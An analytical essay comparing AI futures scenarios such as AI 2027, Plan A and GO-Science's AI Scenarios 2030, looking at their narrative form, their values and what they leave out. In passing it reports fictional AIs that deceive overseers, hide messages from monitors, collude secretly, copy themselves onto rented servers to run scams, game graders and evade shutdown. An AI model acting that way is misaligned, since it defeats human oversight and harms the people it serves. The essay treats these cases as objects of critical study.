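Whether AI 2027 is a sociotechnical fiction depends mostly on how readers treat it. The supplements and the authors' track records give it some technical authority, but the authors call it a forecast and describe their doubts. If an official copied Agent-3's arrival date into a budget as though it were settled, the date would become a sociotechnical fiction in that setting, but not for a forecaster who treated it as a guess.

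### What stories make hard to write

Stories tend to center on conflict, the decisions of a few actors, and a clear ending, whereas institutional change is often routine, gradual, and open-ended. An agency hires inspectors, a court narrows a rule, or a company's lawyers become more cautious after a settlement, and ten years later an industry works differently. Such change is difficult to put in a scene because nobody in particular decided on it.

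AI 2027 shows two of these preferences. Rivalry drives its plot, and both of its endings settle humanity's future. Slow institutions appear mainly as obstacles, like the Pentagon's procurement office or the drug regulators whose approval of Agent-5's medicines is "excruciatingly slow". The charge that stories exaggerate individuals fits less well. No human character has a name, a family or a change of heart the reader can follow. The actors are companies, governments and AIs, so AI 2027 often reads more like a history textbook than a novel.

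Scenarios can also be about slow change. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a story in which businesses can't use AI for much until they have adapted it, reviewed its security and trained their staff. Private funding for huge new training facilities dries up, and the transformation is gradual. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay includes a year in which excitement about AI fades. In Plan A, which the AI Futures Project wrote to work things out "step by step", much of the plot consists of licensing chips and inspecting data centers.

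So the form makes slow change harder to write about but doesn't exclude it. Readers may contribute more to the bias than writers do. They are probably more likely to tell a friend about a story in which AI kills everyone than one about staff training. If so, the best-known scenarios will be more dramatic than average, even if every writer aimed only for accuracy.

### How fiction can help a forecaster

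Writing a forecast as a story makes the forecaster check that its parts fit together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal, because research also needs computing power for experiments and good judgement about which experiments to run. The team had to decide how these limits would work before it could write the next month.

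Checking a forecast for consistency can reveal errors, but passing the check doesn't show that the forecast is right. The solution to a detective novel fits all the clues because the author wrote the clues to fit it. Many futures are consistent with what people knew in 2025, including some in which AI research runs into a limit that no character in AI 2027 mentions.

Fiction may also anticipate events that extending a trend would miss. In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that science fiction has "demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change". Their examples are cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy, which fiction explored before they became real. They recommend using stories alongside surveys and models, especially for thinking about breaks from a trend.

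Three successes don't establish predictive value without a count of the failures, and science fiction has many failed predictions, such as moon colonies and robot butlers. A better test would be to list the changes imagined in every novel that a magazine reviewed in 1960 and count how many happened. RAND's team also thanks Kokotajlo for feedback, so its review isn't a completely independent endorsement of his way of working. It is easy to accept the weaker claim that a story can raise a question that a graph of past progress can't answer, such as what an AI will do when it first has something to hide.

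### Reading AI 2027 as science fiction

One online essay treats AI 2027 as hard science fiction, the kind that takes a premise literally and works out what follows. Here the premise is that AI can improve itself until it far exceeds people. The essay finds two ancient plots in the race ending, one in which pride leads to a fall and one in which an adviser betrays the king. It compares the aligned superintelligence in the slowdown ending to a genie that safely grants any number of wishes.

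The essay's best point is that AI 2027 never considers whether aligning a superintelligence might be impossible. The slowdown ending depends on alignment being possible. The race ending depends on something similar, though the essay doesn't mention it, because Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. If neither humans nor AIs could control the goals of a more intelligent system, both endings would have to change.

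The essay suggests that the writers left this out because the story is more interesting if alignment can succeed, but they may think that it can. They describe how it might work, with humans reading Safer-1's thoughts, learning which kinds of training produce which goals, and then using each trusted model to check the next. Comparing the result to a genie doesn't show which of these steps would fail.

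Agent-4 also resembles the treacherous adviser, a stock character in literature. *AI 2027* attributes its deception to training that rewarded it for seeming honest wherever nobody could check. This is a claim about how training works, and its resemblance to fiction doesn't affect whether it is true.

A convention could even come true because so many writers have used it. Language models learn by predicting text, including many stories about AIs that turn on their makers. The AI Futures Project suggests that this is why science fiction tropes sometimes appear in the behavior of real AI systems. It doesn't present a study to support this explanation, but if the explanation is right, a scenario could borrow its plot from fiction and still be accurate.

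### What would show that genre drove a choice

Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending of AI 2027 was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome, which comes close to admitting that they shaped the plot to fit the ending.

AI 2027 also tones down some science fiction conventions. In the race ending, the AI Futures Project explains in a box that Agent-5 doesn't talk anyone into treason with a few lines of text. The team wasn't sure that a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, and it knew that such claims make readers skeptical. The second reason concerns the audience rather than the evidence, but it still made the story less like science fiction. Many readers of the genre would also expect Agent-4 to try to escape from its data center, but it has little reason to, since the company is about to let it design its own successor.

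A stronger sign would be an event that stays in the plot while the reason for it changes, and neuralese comes close. If it doesn't arrive, the AI Futures Project writes, other things might happen that are "functionally similar for our story". AIs might think in an artificial language or learn to hide messages in innocent-looking English. If AIs' thoughts could become unreadable in several independent ways, that is a good reason to predict that they will. But a writer who needed a villain with secrets would also look for another explanation if the first one failed. The team concedes in the box that AIs might still think in mostly honest English when they automate AI research, which would make the story more optimistic, but doesn't compare the odds. If the team had considered readable thoughts more likely and written the other version anyway, that would be fairly clear evidence of a dramatic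 choice.

The team scrapped a complete draft and started again before publishing the story. Comparing that draft with the published version could also show whether the theft and the leak changed with the forecasts or stayed in the story regardless.

An experiment could test the influence of the story form more directly. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same estimates of computing power, security and AI progress, then ask one group to write a story and the other to list the 20 most important events it expected, with a probability for each. If spies, whistleblowers and narrow votes appeared in most of the stories but few of the lists, the story form would be the most likely cause.

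## What the scenarios count as a good ending

To write a good ending, a writer has to decide what counts as good, so the endings are the most direct evidence of the writers' values. Plan A is easier to interpret because it is a recommendation. AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings, but it prefers the slowdown and predicts in a note that most people in that ending would find the long run "overall very positive compared to their 2025 expectations".

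| | AI 2027, race ending | AI 2027, slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Consensus-1, an AI that the American and Chinese AIs design together | A committee of executives and officials, or whoever takes over from it | Human governments, except that AIs have the last word on the use of force |
| Who is alive | Nobody after 2030, apart from stored brain scans | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone, probably without aging |
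| What people do all day | Until 2030, enjoy entertainment or pretend to work | Consume, practice religion or live simply, with an AI adviser | Mostly live on the dividend |
| What comes next | AIs do research and spread through space | People and AIs settle the solar system and go further | Superintelligences help governments plan a future in space |

### Two similar versions of 2029

AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, has two endings that an ordinary person could hardly tell apart in 2029. In the race ending, people have cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and an "incredibly luxurious universal basic income", until the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, people also have cures, along with a generous income and more entertainment than they can use.

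AI 2027 evidently doesn't count abundance alone as a good ending. The people in its race ending have abundance but are months from death, because the AI doesn't care whether they live and they have no way to stop it.

The slowdown ending clearly gives people only the first of these. Its AI is on the side of the humans who control it, but they are a "tiny circle". The AI answers the public's questions honestly "except on certain topics", and its skill at public relations quiets much of the dissent. An appendix leaves open whether the Oversight Committee will share its power or keep it for good. A note to the race ending quotes C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* on "conditioners", people who can shape all later generations as they please. The note identifies the conditioners as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and as the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

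The public has no say over space either. In July 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to the American AI, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China or its people. They agree that Safer-4 will get the property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, plus a few percent more for helping to overthrow the Chinese government. Only the White House gets an accurate report of the deal, and everyone else is told about a decoy peace treaty. A new AI then enforces the real deal, which no later order can override, so DeepCent-2 permanently owns part of space even in the ending where humanity survives.

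Both endings of AI 2027 also finish with research and expansion into space. Agent-4's utopia consists of laboratories, particle colliders and rings of satellites around the sun. In the slowdown ending, people terraform planets while AIs reflect on the meaning of existence. Someone who thinks expansion is good in itself would have to explain why Agent-4's version is a disaster. AI 2027's answer is that humans aren't there to enjoy it, which most readers will accept.

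### Plan A's handover

In Plan A, the good life starts before superintelligence. AIs as capable as top human geniuses cure cancer by 2035 and produce growth of about 100 percent a year. Alexander describes the benefits briefly: "Various diseases get cured. Various social ills get ended."

The largest political change comes around 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander divides government into two layers. People keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day decisions. The "sovereignty layer" is final control over things like nuclear missiles, and it goes to AIs once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. If a president tried to seize power or launch missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or cheating on the treaty, come from misaligned humans. According to ITmedia's summary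 of the plan, AIs also take control of infrastructure and the armed forces.

Superintelligence requires a further step, because a proof that genius-level AIs are safe doesn't cover much smarter ones. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. Narrative flow partly explains why Plan A ends its delay in 2040, when the controls still seem to be working. In practice, the AIs would advise on the date. Alexander doesn't say what happens if the AIs are ready and the public isn't.

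The two layers would also be hard to separate in a crisis. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an American election, and each orders the army to remove the other. An AI that controls the army has to obey one of them or neither, and any of these choices could decide who governs. AI 2027's appendix on power grabs suggests that military AIs could stay out of such a crisis and leave it to human soldiers, but that won't be possible if the AIs have replaced the soldiers.

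A defender could rightly reply that constitutions already restrict presidents, and that a president who can't stage a coup has lost nothing worth keeping. But people can amend a constitution and replace the judges who interpret it.

Reversibility matters here because it is part of the AI Futures Project's own case for Plan A. The project objects to a race partly because it might leave a tiny group, or "possibly just a single individual", in control of the only army of superintelligences. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo defends Plan A as a way to spread power widely and keep choices reversible. This defence is fairly strong through the 2030s, when many companies have similar AIs, outsiders can read the research, and governments can leave the limit on AI's capabilities where it is.

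The handover, by contrast, has to be difficult to reverse, because it protects against coups only if no leader can take the missiles back. A rule that let two-thirds of several legislatures revoke it together, for example, would keep some of the protection without making the handover permanent. In the scenario's defense, the handover comes only after years of testing and much work on alignment. But AIs that obey reliably may still reason badly about right and wrong. When a reader raised a similar worry, one of the AI Futures Project's writers agreed that making AIs competent at philosophy might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully, but still thought that people should mostly be handing problems over to AIs by that point.

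### Who gets the galaxies

Plan A's most unusual ideas about a good society are in its epilogue and a supplement on space. Alexander says the team took them out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too weird. The fear was reasonable, since one reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of the piece was too "out there" for politicians anyway. The decision is understandable, but it means an official who reads only the main text will miss some of what the plan is for.

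*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post by a reader who would be grateful for Plan A's future, describes how the epilogue divides space. People receive claims to its resources and can sell them for assets on Earth. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, and today's distribution of wealth carries over into permanent ownership of the universe. Everyone has universal rights and is rich by 2026 standards, but a permanent underclass remains. One idea in the epilogue is to set aside 10 percent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.

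The post argues that owning more galaxies would mean living longer, because a mind needs usable energy to keep running. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. But even one galaxy contains something like a hundred billion stars, so its owner wouldn't notice the shortage for a very long time. The post's historical argument is stronger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

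The post proposes banning the sale of claims, or allocating only the first thousand light-years now and holding a new competition for each further thousand. The second scheme would not reach the Andromeda galaxy until about the 2,500th round, so nearly everything would stay undecided for a long time. Plan A's supplement apparently considers something similar: distributing 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. The supplement also warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide their share will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position. That warning seems to apply to the epilogue too, because a person who expects to buy galaxies has a reason to get rich first.

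Other writers doubt that anyone should settle these questions yet. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that company shares will one day buy galaxies to a "huge lack of imagination". Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives a reason delay could matter so much. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbors might not find out for millions of years, too late for any police force to act. Any rules would therefore have to travel with the first spacecraft, and people could hardly change them after launch.

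### What the endings assume and what they leave thin

Both scenarios treat long life, security and expansion into space as plainly good. Altman and Amodei promise much the same kind of abundance in their essays. Alexander mentions the end of aging in parentheses ("we've probably conquered aging by this point anyway"), as though no one would dispute it.

Alexander does argue for growth. He thinks that opposing technology has usually led to poverty and early death, and that too much opposition traps whole civilizations in pessimism. He also says Plan A would deliver more than people who want to go faster hope for. The economist Tyler Cowen may hope for double-digit growth in the 2030s, but Plan A offers triple digits. It also offers the cancer cure Marc Andreessen wants by 2035 instead of 2050. Alexander therefore disagrees with the accelerationists about risk and timing, and much less about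 the goal.

Meaningful work, self-government, equality and ecological limits get less attention, though the scenarios acknowledge most of these gaps. AI 2027 warns that people could spend their lives in "an opium haze" of luxury, and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, which is about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. It also says that inequality "skyrockets". But nobody in the story changes the economy to address either problem.

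The slowdown ending is weakest on ecology. In the race ending, the robot economy grows "too fast to avoid pollution" and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The slowdown ending has similar zones and extremely fast growth, yet its cities become clean and the story never mentions the pollution. Perhaps humans in control would set limits, but the story doesn't show them doing so.

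Alexander names two dangers of rapid growth in Plan A: a new arms race, and someone turning medical technology into a weapon. He illustrates the first by comparing two economies over ten years. An economy that doubled every year for that long would grow about a thousandfold. If the world's energy use grew in proportion, it would rise from roughly 20 terawatts today to about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet dangerously. More efficient machines or factories in space might avoid this, but without them a good ending needs slower growth.

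### The Gebru and Torres thesis

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 article, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that visions like these come from the same seven ideologies, which form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, which could contain far more people than are alive now.

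Gebru and Torres claim that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that their shared utopia helps explain why people are trying to build AGI. They trace the movements back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, for example, popularized the word "transhumanism" and led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres would prefer AI systems with narrow, well-defined purposes, which engineers can test.

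There is good evidence that the scenarios are related to transhumanism and longtermism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and William MacAskill, who helped to develop longtermism, is among AI 2027's named reviewers. AI 2027 lists a few matters that society must decide together in 2029, including property in space, the rights of digital minds, and whether people may upload their brains and make unlimited copies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, to which AI 2027 refers its readers, likewise calls for early work on digital beings' rights and claims to resources beyond Earth. People from other traditions, such as trade unionists or bishops, would probably put other matters first.

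The link to eugenics is much weaker. Eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and nobody in the good endings wants this. AI 2027 comes closest in its race ending, where AIs breed humanlike creatures to approve of everything the AIs do, but it presents this as a horror.

Gebru and Torres also put people who want to stop AI in the same bundle as people who want to speed it up. They can defend this because both sides may want the same utopia and disagree only about how to get there safely. Alexander's offer to the accelerationists fits that defence well. The thesis therefore explains the endings better than the warnings. A person can fear an AI takeover without wanting to own a galaxy, and many people who have never heard of transhumanism want a cure for cancer.

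### Apocalypse and paradise

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) traces stories about AI back to much older millenarian movements, which believe that a catastrophe will soon replace the present world with a perfect one. According to Thelot, these movements' stories go through six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In stories about AI, the trials are mass unemployment and disorder, the threat is a misaligned superintelligence, and the rescuers are the researchers who solve alignment.

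The slowdown ending follows this pattern fairly closely, with a few dozen alignment researchers as saviors. The race ending breaks it, since nobody is rescued and the utopia belongs to the AIs. Plan A also fits awkwardly, because catastrophe has to come before paradise in a millenarian story, and Plan A is an attempt to reach paradise without it. Its rescuers are also diplomats and people who count chips. Thelot mentions that some scholars reserve the word "millennialism" for a peaceful arrival of the new age, which is closer to Plan A.

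At least one reader, Twyman, responds in religious terms. In *The Good News*, he describes feeling existential dread after AI 2027 and relief on finding Plan A, in which, he writes, "our children and grandchildren will all live in the New Eden, the New Jerusalem". He had hoped for a cure for cancer and a reversal of aging by 2030, and now expects them in his seventies and eighties. One reader's reaction doesn't show what the writers intended.

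Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But a warning can resemble scripture or science fiction and still be true, and Thelot's own secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. Their failure is a fair reason to start out skeptical, but most came from religious claims that nobody could investigate, and the list could not include a correct prediction because nobody would have survived to add it.

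Thelot's better question is who gets into paradise. Thelot expects it to be the people who can afford the technology. Plan A addresses this by giving everyone rights and a share, but that solution may not last if people can sell their shares.

### Whether other people would call it good

Semafor wrote that Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. That is somewhat unfair, since the plan assumes this only of America. Larsen wants more research into whether Plan A is feasible and desirable. The fairy-tale objection is about feasibility, so readers who find the plan implausible can still ask whether they would want its outcome.

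Semafor also says that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even without further improvement. If so, people might get some of the benefits promised in Plan A without superintelligence or a handover, though presumably not the end of aging.

The Amish are a useful test of these endings because they already live among people who want more technology than they do. They accept or refuse a machine mostly according to what it would do to their community. They could see much of Plan A as good, including peace, an end to hunger and cures for sick children. They might not want to live for a thousand years, but the plan doesn't require anyone to. AI 2027 also includes people who turn to religion or reject consumerism.

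Both scenarios seem able to accommodate people who refuse these goods for themselves, but accommodating people who object to what society does as a whole is harder. Someone who can turn down a medical treatment still can't opt out of living under AIs that control the army. An Amish family could keep its farm and horses, but it couldn't stop the auction of the galaxies. A share of the proceeds wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks nobody should own a galaxy.

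## Scenarios that start from other assumptions

AI 2027 and Plan A both assume that AI will soon be able to do nearly all AI research, and that whoever leads in AI could control almost everything. Other writers drop one or both of these assumptions. In some of their scenarios, Europe does well, regulators have time to act, and most people keep their jobs, outcomes that AI 2027 hardly allows for.

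### When progress is slow or dispersed

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures. They differ in how fast AI improves and how far a few developers dominate, and each has two endings.

In the slowest scenario, the *Plateau*, developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and an economic downturn scares off investors. Developers turn to compressing models to run on phones, and grassroots groups adapt these models to local languages and needs. Europe uses the slowdown to catch up, and by the end of 2025 the top AI company in one member state nearly matches the American and Chinese leaders.

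In the *Plateau*, the United States and China are still fighting a trade war, but talk of an AI arms race fades because defense analysts no longer think AI will give either side a decisive military advantage. On this account, the race depends at least as much on what governments believe about AI as on how they feel about each other. The *Plateau* reverses the process in AI 2027, where the General Secretary starts racing once hawks convince him that AI is decisive.

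In the first ending, *A Bright Winter*, one company makes a last enormous training run in 2027 and gains little from it. AI stocks crash, but daily life keeps improving because cheap open models remain available and most people have time to adapt. The second, *Decentralised Mayhem*, is a warning that open systems are not automatically safer. An American company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, and a research group removes its safeguards. Hackers then use it to attack shops, shipping networks and town governments, and AI companies sell the victims protection.

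In *Big AI*, progress is moderate, and three American companies have about 85 percent of the market. AI agents are very useful but still need human oversight. In the ending called *Silicon Blackmail*, the European Union tries to limit how these companies use training data. The companies warn that they might leave, and the EU backs down because European businesses can't work without them. The companies make the same threat to American states that want to audit hiring software. AI 2027 also warns about concentrated power, but there it comes from superhuman AI rather than ordinary commercial dependence.

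In *Diplomacy*, an AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. The sum is small, but the incident causes alarm. In the better ending, *Licensed Utopia*, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031. Companies need a license to develop advanced AI and pay a 25 percent tax, and the members divide the revenue according to population and development needs. A supermajority of members can vote to raise the limit on AI capabilities.

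This is more generous to the Global South than Plan A, in which the two powers make the main decisions. A writer who starts with dozens of countries taking part in the decisions has to explain how they share the money.

Events since the attack on Hugging Face have partly tested the premise that a scare produces a treaty. By November 2026, the United States and China had got no further than a warning channel and more talks, although the countries in *Diplomacy* also take about four years to reach a treaty.

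The other two scenarios, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, are closer to AI 2027. One ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, and in another, AI systems try to consolidate their own power.

### The same AI in two different economies

For *AI Scenarios 2030*, which came out in June 2026, GO-Science scored five futures from 1 to 5 on six dimensions:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
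|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 (2 in an annex) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good, since a 5 for labor displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers. A score of 1 can still involve substantial change. For example, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even at the lowest capability score.

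In the scenarios in the third and fourth rows, AI can do most of what a person working remotely could do. In Augmented Growth, several American companies compete, while law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. The others spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that AI was supposed to bring to Britain.

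In AI 2027, the AIs' capabilities determine most of what happens to everyone else. If GO-Science's pair of scenarios is plausible, we could forecast AI's capabilities perfectly and still not know whether ordinary people would get richer or poorer. The pair can't show that either outcome is likely, because GO-Science chose the combinations of scores and then wrote stories to fit them.

Open Frontier similarly suggests that slow progress would not make the safety debate unnecessary. In its scenario, there are considerable layoffs even though progress slows down, and rogue AI systems gather resources and evade shutdown.

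GO-Science assumes a race between the United States and China even in futures where AI progress is slow. It warns that slower progress would make China more likely to overtake the United States, with "potentially enormous implications for the global order". In the *Plateau*, by contrast, the race fades.

Take-Off has a plot familiar from AI 2027. The United States merges its leading companies into a public-private partnership, China nationalizes its AI sector, and an AI hides its goals. A memo leaks, and AI companies pay people to record their screens while they solve problems. GO-Science doesn't list AI 2027 among its references, so it may have picked up these details from the many experts it consulted, or they may by now be common in writing about AI.

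### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as gradually. They say they are describing "a worldview rather than defending a proposition", so the essay suits the study of imaginaries better than most forecasts do.

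In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use the product, and only later do people and organizations change how they work to make the most of it. Each step has its own limits on speed, and progress in inventing methods doesn't remove the limits on how fast people and organizations change how they work.

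In the standard example, factory owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades because it meant new buildings and new ways of organizing work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model today is in a similar position. Somebody has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, connect it to patient records, and work out what doctors should do when they disagree with it.

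The important people in this future are therefore those AI 2027 leaves out for being slow, such as hospital managers, insurers, regulators and judges. Their slowness helps because it gives them time to notice mistakes. People keep control of AI, and controlling it becomes a large part of their work.

This worldview is in some ways closer to a sociotechnical imaginary than Plan A is, because the essay, though new, defends an existing order. Safety agencies, courts and standards bodies already work on the assumption that a new technology arrives gradually and that they can adjust their rules as they learn about it. The United States and China would have to build new institutions for Plan A, but nobody has to for this future.

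*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be right, but frightening stories also attract people, and neither kind of appeal is evidence about AI. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects to the word "normal" on the grounds that AI is much harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

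A review on the law site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as "normal" technology is an argument against early legislation about AGI, but not against laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* deliberately leaves out the more distant future, and this is its biggest gap. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, so they see no need to imagine the world any further ahead. Plan A probably goes too far in specifying who will own the galaxies, but it gives much more help than *AI as Normal Technology* to readers who want to know what people should do if AI stops being normal.

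### Common ground, for about a year

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points on which the two camps agree. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

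Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. All of them expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. They think many tests of AI will soon be too easy, but that even in 2029 an AI might fail to book a flight to Paris and then lie about it.

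The camps agree on several policies. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they oppose letting today's AIs control critical systems. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. A politician could support these measures without deciding which camp is right.

The two groups still disagree about how much weight to give test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, however well the AIs do on tests. They also doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world. The AI 2027 team treats some tests as important evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research.

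One of the 11 points was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Both sides held this view in November 2025, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". A year later Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Little of the agreement about dates remains, but the agreement about policy doesn't depend on it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a "middle ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. This fits the list of agreements, which says a lot about what to do now but little about where AI is heading.

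### Checking slow progress against 2026

The *Plateau* is already wrong about 2026. In it, AI companies have stopped making much progress by the end of that year and can't raise money for larger models. But GO-Science reports that spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. By February 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, succeeding around 50 percent of the time. Europe also has no company that nearly matches the leaders.

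Nothing that happened in 2026 rules out a later plateau. In GO-Science's two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, because of shortages of computing power and data in one and a conflict that disrupts supply chains in the other. But GO-Science now assumes faster progress in its slow scenarios than it used to. It renamed and rewrote *AI Disappoints*, a scenario from its earlier set, because it now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

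Narayanan and Kapoor's view is easier to defend because their main claim is about how fast people put AI to use. The 12-hour figure comes from well-defined software tasks, and Narayanan argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. GO-Science likewise allows that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. ChatGPT's weekly users grew extremely fast, from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but user counts don't measure whether businesses have reorganized production around AI.

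Some evidence counts against them more directly. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents of 2026 come much closer to that than anything available when he said it, though people can reasonably disagree about whether they meet his condition.

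The other is the speed of AI research. In a passage that Asterisk reprints, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is the kind of evidence they had in mind, though it concerns only the first of Narayanan's steps. If the estimate holds up at other companies, the argument for slow change will rest almost entirely on the later steps.

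### A future built on refusal

None of these sets has an ending in which people choose to do without advanced AI. *Diplomacy* comes closest. After Nova's escape, a small group of "AI-refusers" grows into a movement of millions. They hold gatherings without technology, support businesses that guarantee human service, and begin to influence European policy. Then an American company announces that its newest model is too dangerous to release, the American President works out a compromise with his Chinese counterpart, and *Licensed Utopia* never mentions the refusers again.

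A writer could follow the refusers further using material from Özcan and colleagues. Suppose the refusers win a legal right to a human teacher, doctor or judge. In *Licensed Utopia*, the EU proposes keeping the most powerful models in secure public data centers, where companies could use them but not copy them. Other countries resist in that scenario, but in this future they accept, and elected bodies decide what the models may do. For most other purposes, people use small models on their own devices, as they do in the *Plateau*. This future would be a success if people could live well without advanced AI and had a say over the AI that other people use.

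Parts of these scenarios already exist. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings. Austria offers a precedent for refusal. It finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, then held a referendum in 1978 in which a narrow majority voted against switching it on.

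Austria also shows the main weakness of refusing alone. Eight years after the vote, fallout from Chernobyl landed on Austrian farms. A country that refuses advanced AI would be just as exposed to an accident or takeover that started elsewhere. Refusal alone therefore works best if progress is slow or other countries sign a treaty. It will not reassure people who expect an intelligence explosion in the next few years.

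Service from humans could also become a luxury. In *The Agent Economy*, the other ending of *Big AI*, AI does about 40 percent of America's cognitive work, and some customers pay extra for goods and services from humans. Poorer people would presumably be served by AI. A legal right to a human doctor would prevent this only if somebody also paid for the doctors.

### Who acts and who is missing

| Future | Who acts | What drives change | What counts as success | Who is missing |
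|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One company, two governments, then AIs | AI that improves AI; rivalry | Humans survive and keep control | Organized workers; most countries |
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments | A deal that each side can verify | Safe superintelligence and wealth for all | Unions and parties; other countries with a real vote |
| *Plateau* (*A Bright Winter*) | Small developers, local groups, Europe | Shortages of data and money | Cheap, useful AI and time to adapt | People the crash ruined |
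| *Diplomacy* (*Licensed Utopia*) | Treaty members and licensed companies | A frightening incident | AI under control, with shared revenue | The refusers, once talks begin |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | AI companies, employers, the two powers | Six uncertainties in different combinations | Growth, jobs and security for Britain | The British government, on purpose |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Businesses, regulators, people who supervise AI | Gradual adoption | Steady gains under human control | Anyone who has to live with strong AGI |
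| Refusal | Communities and public bodies | People's decisions about where they want AI | A good life without advanced AI | People who can't afford to refuse |

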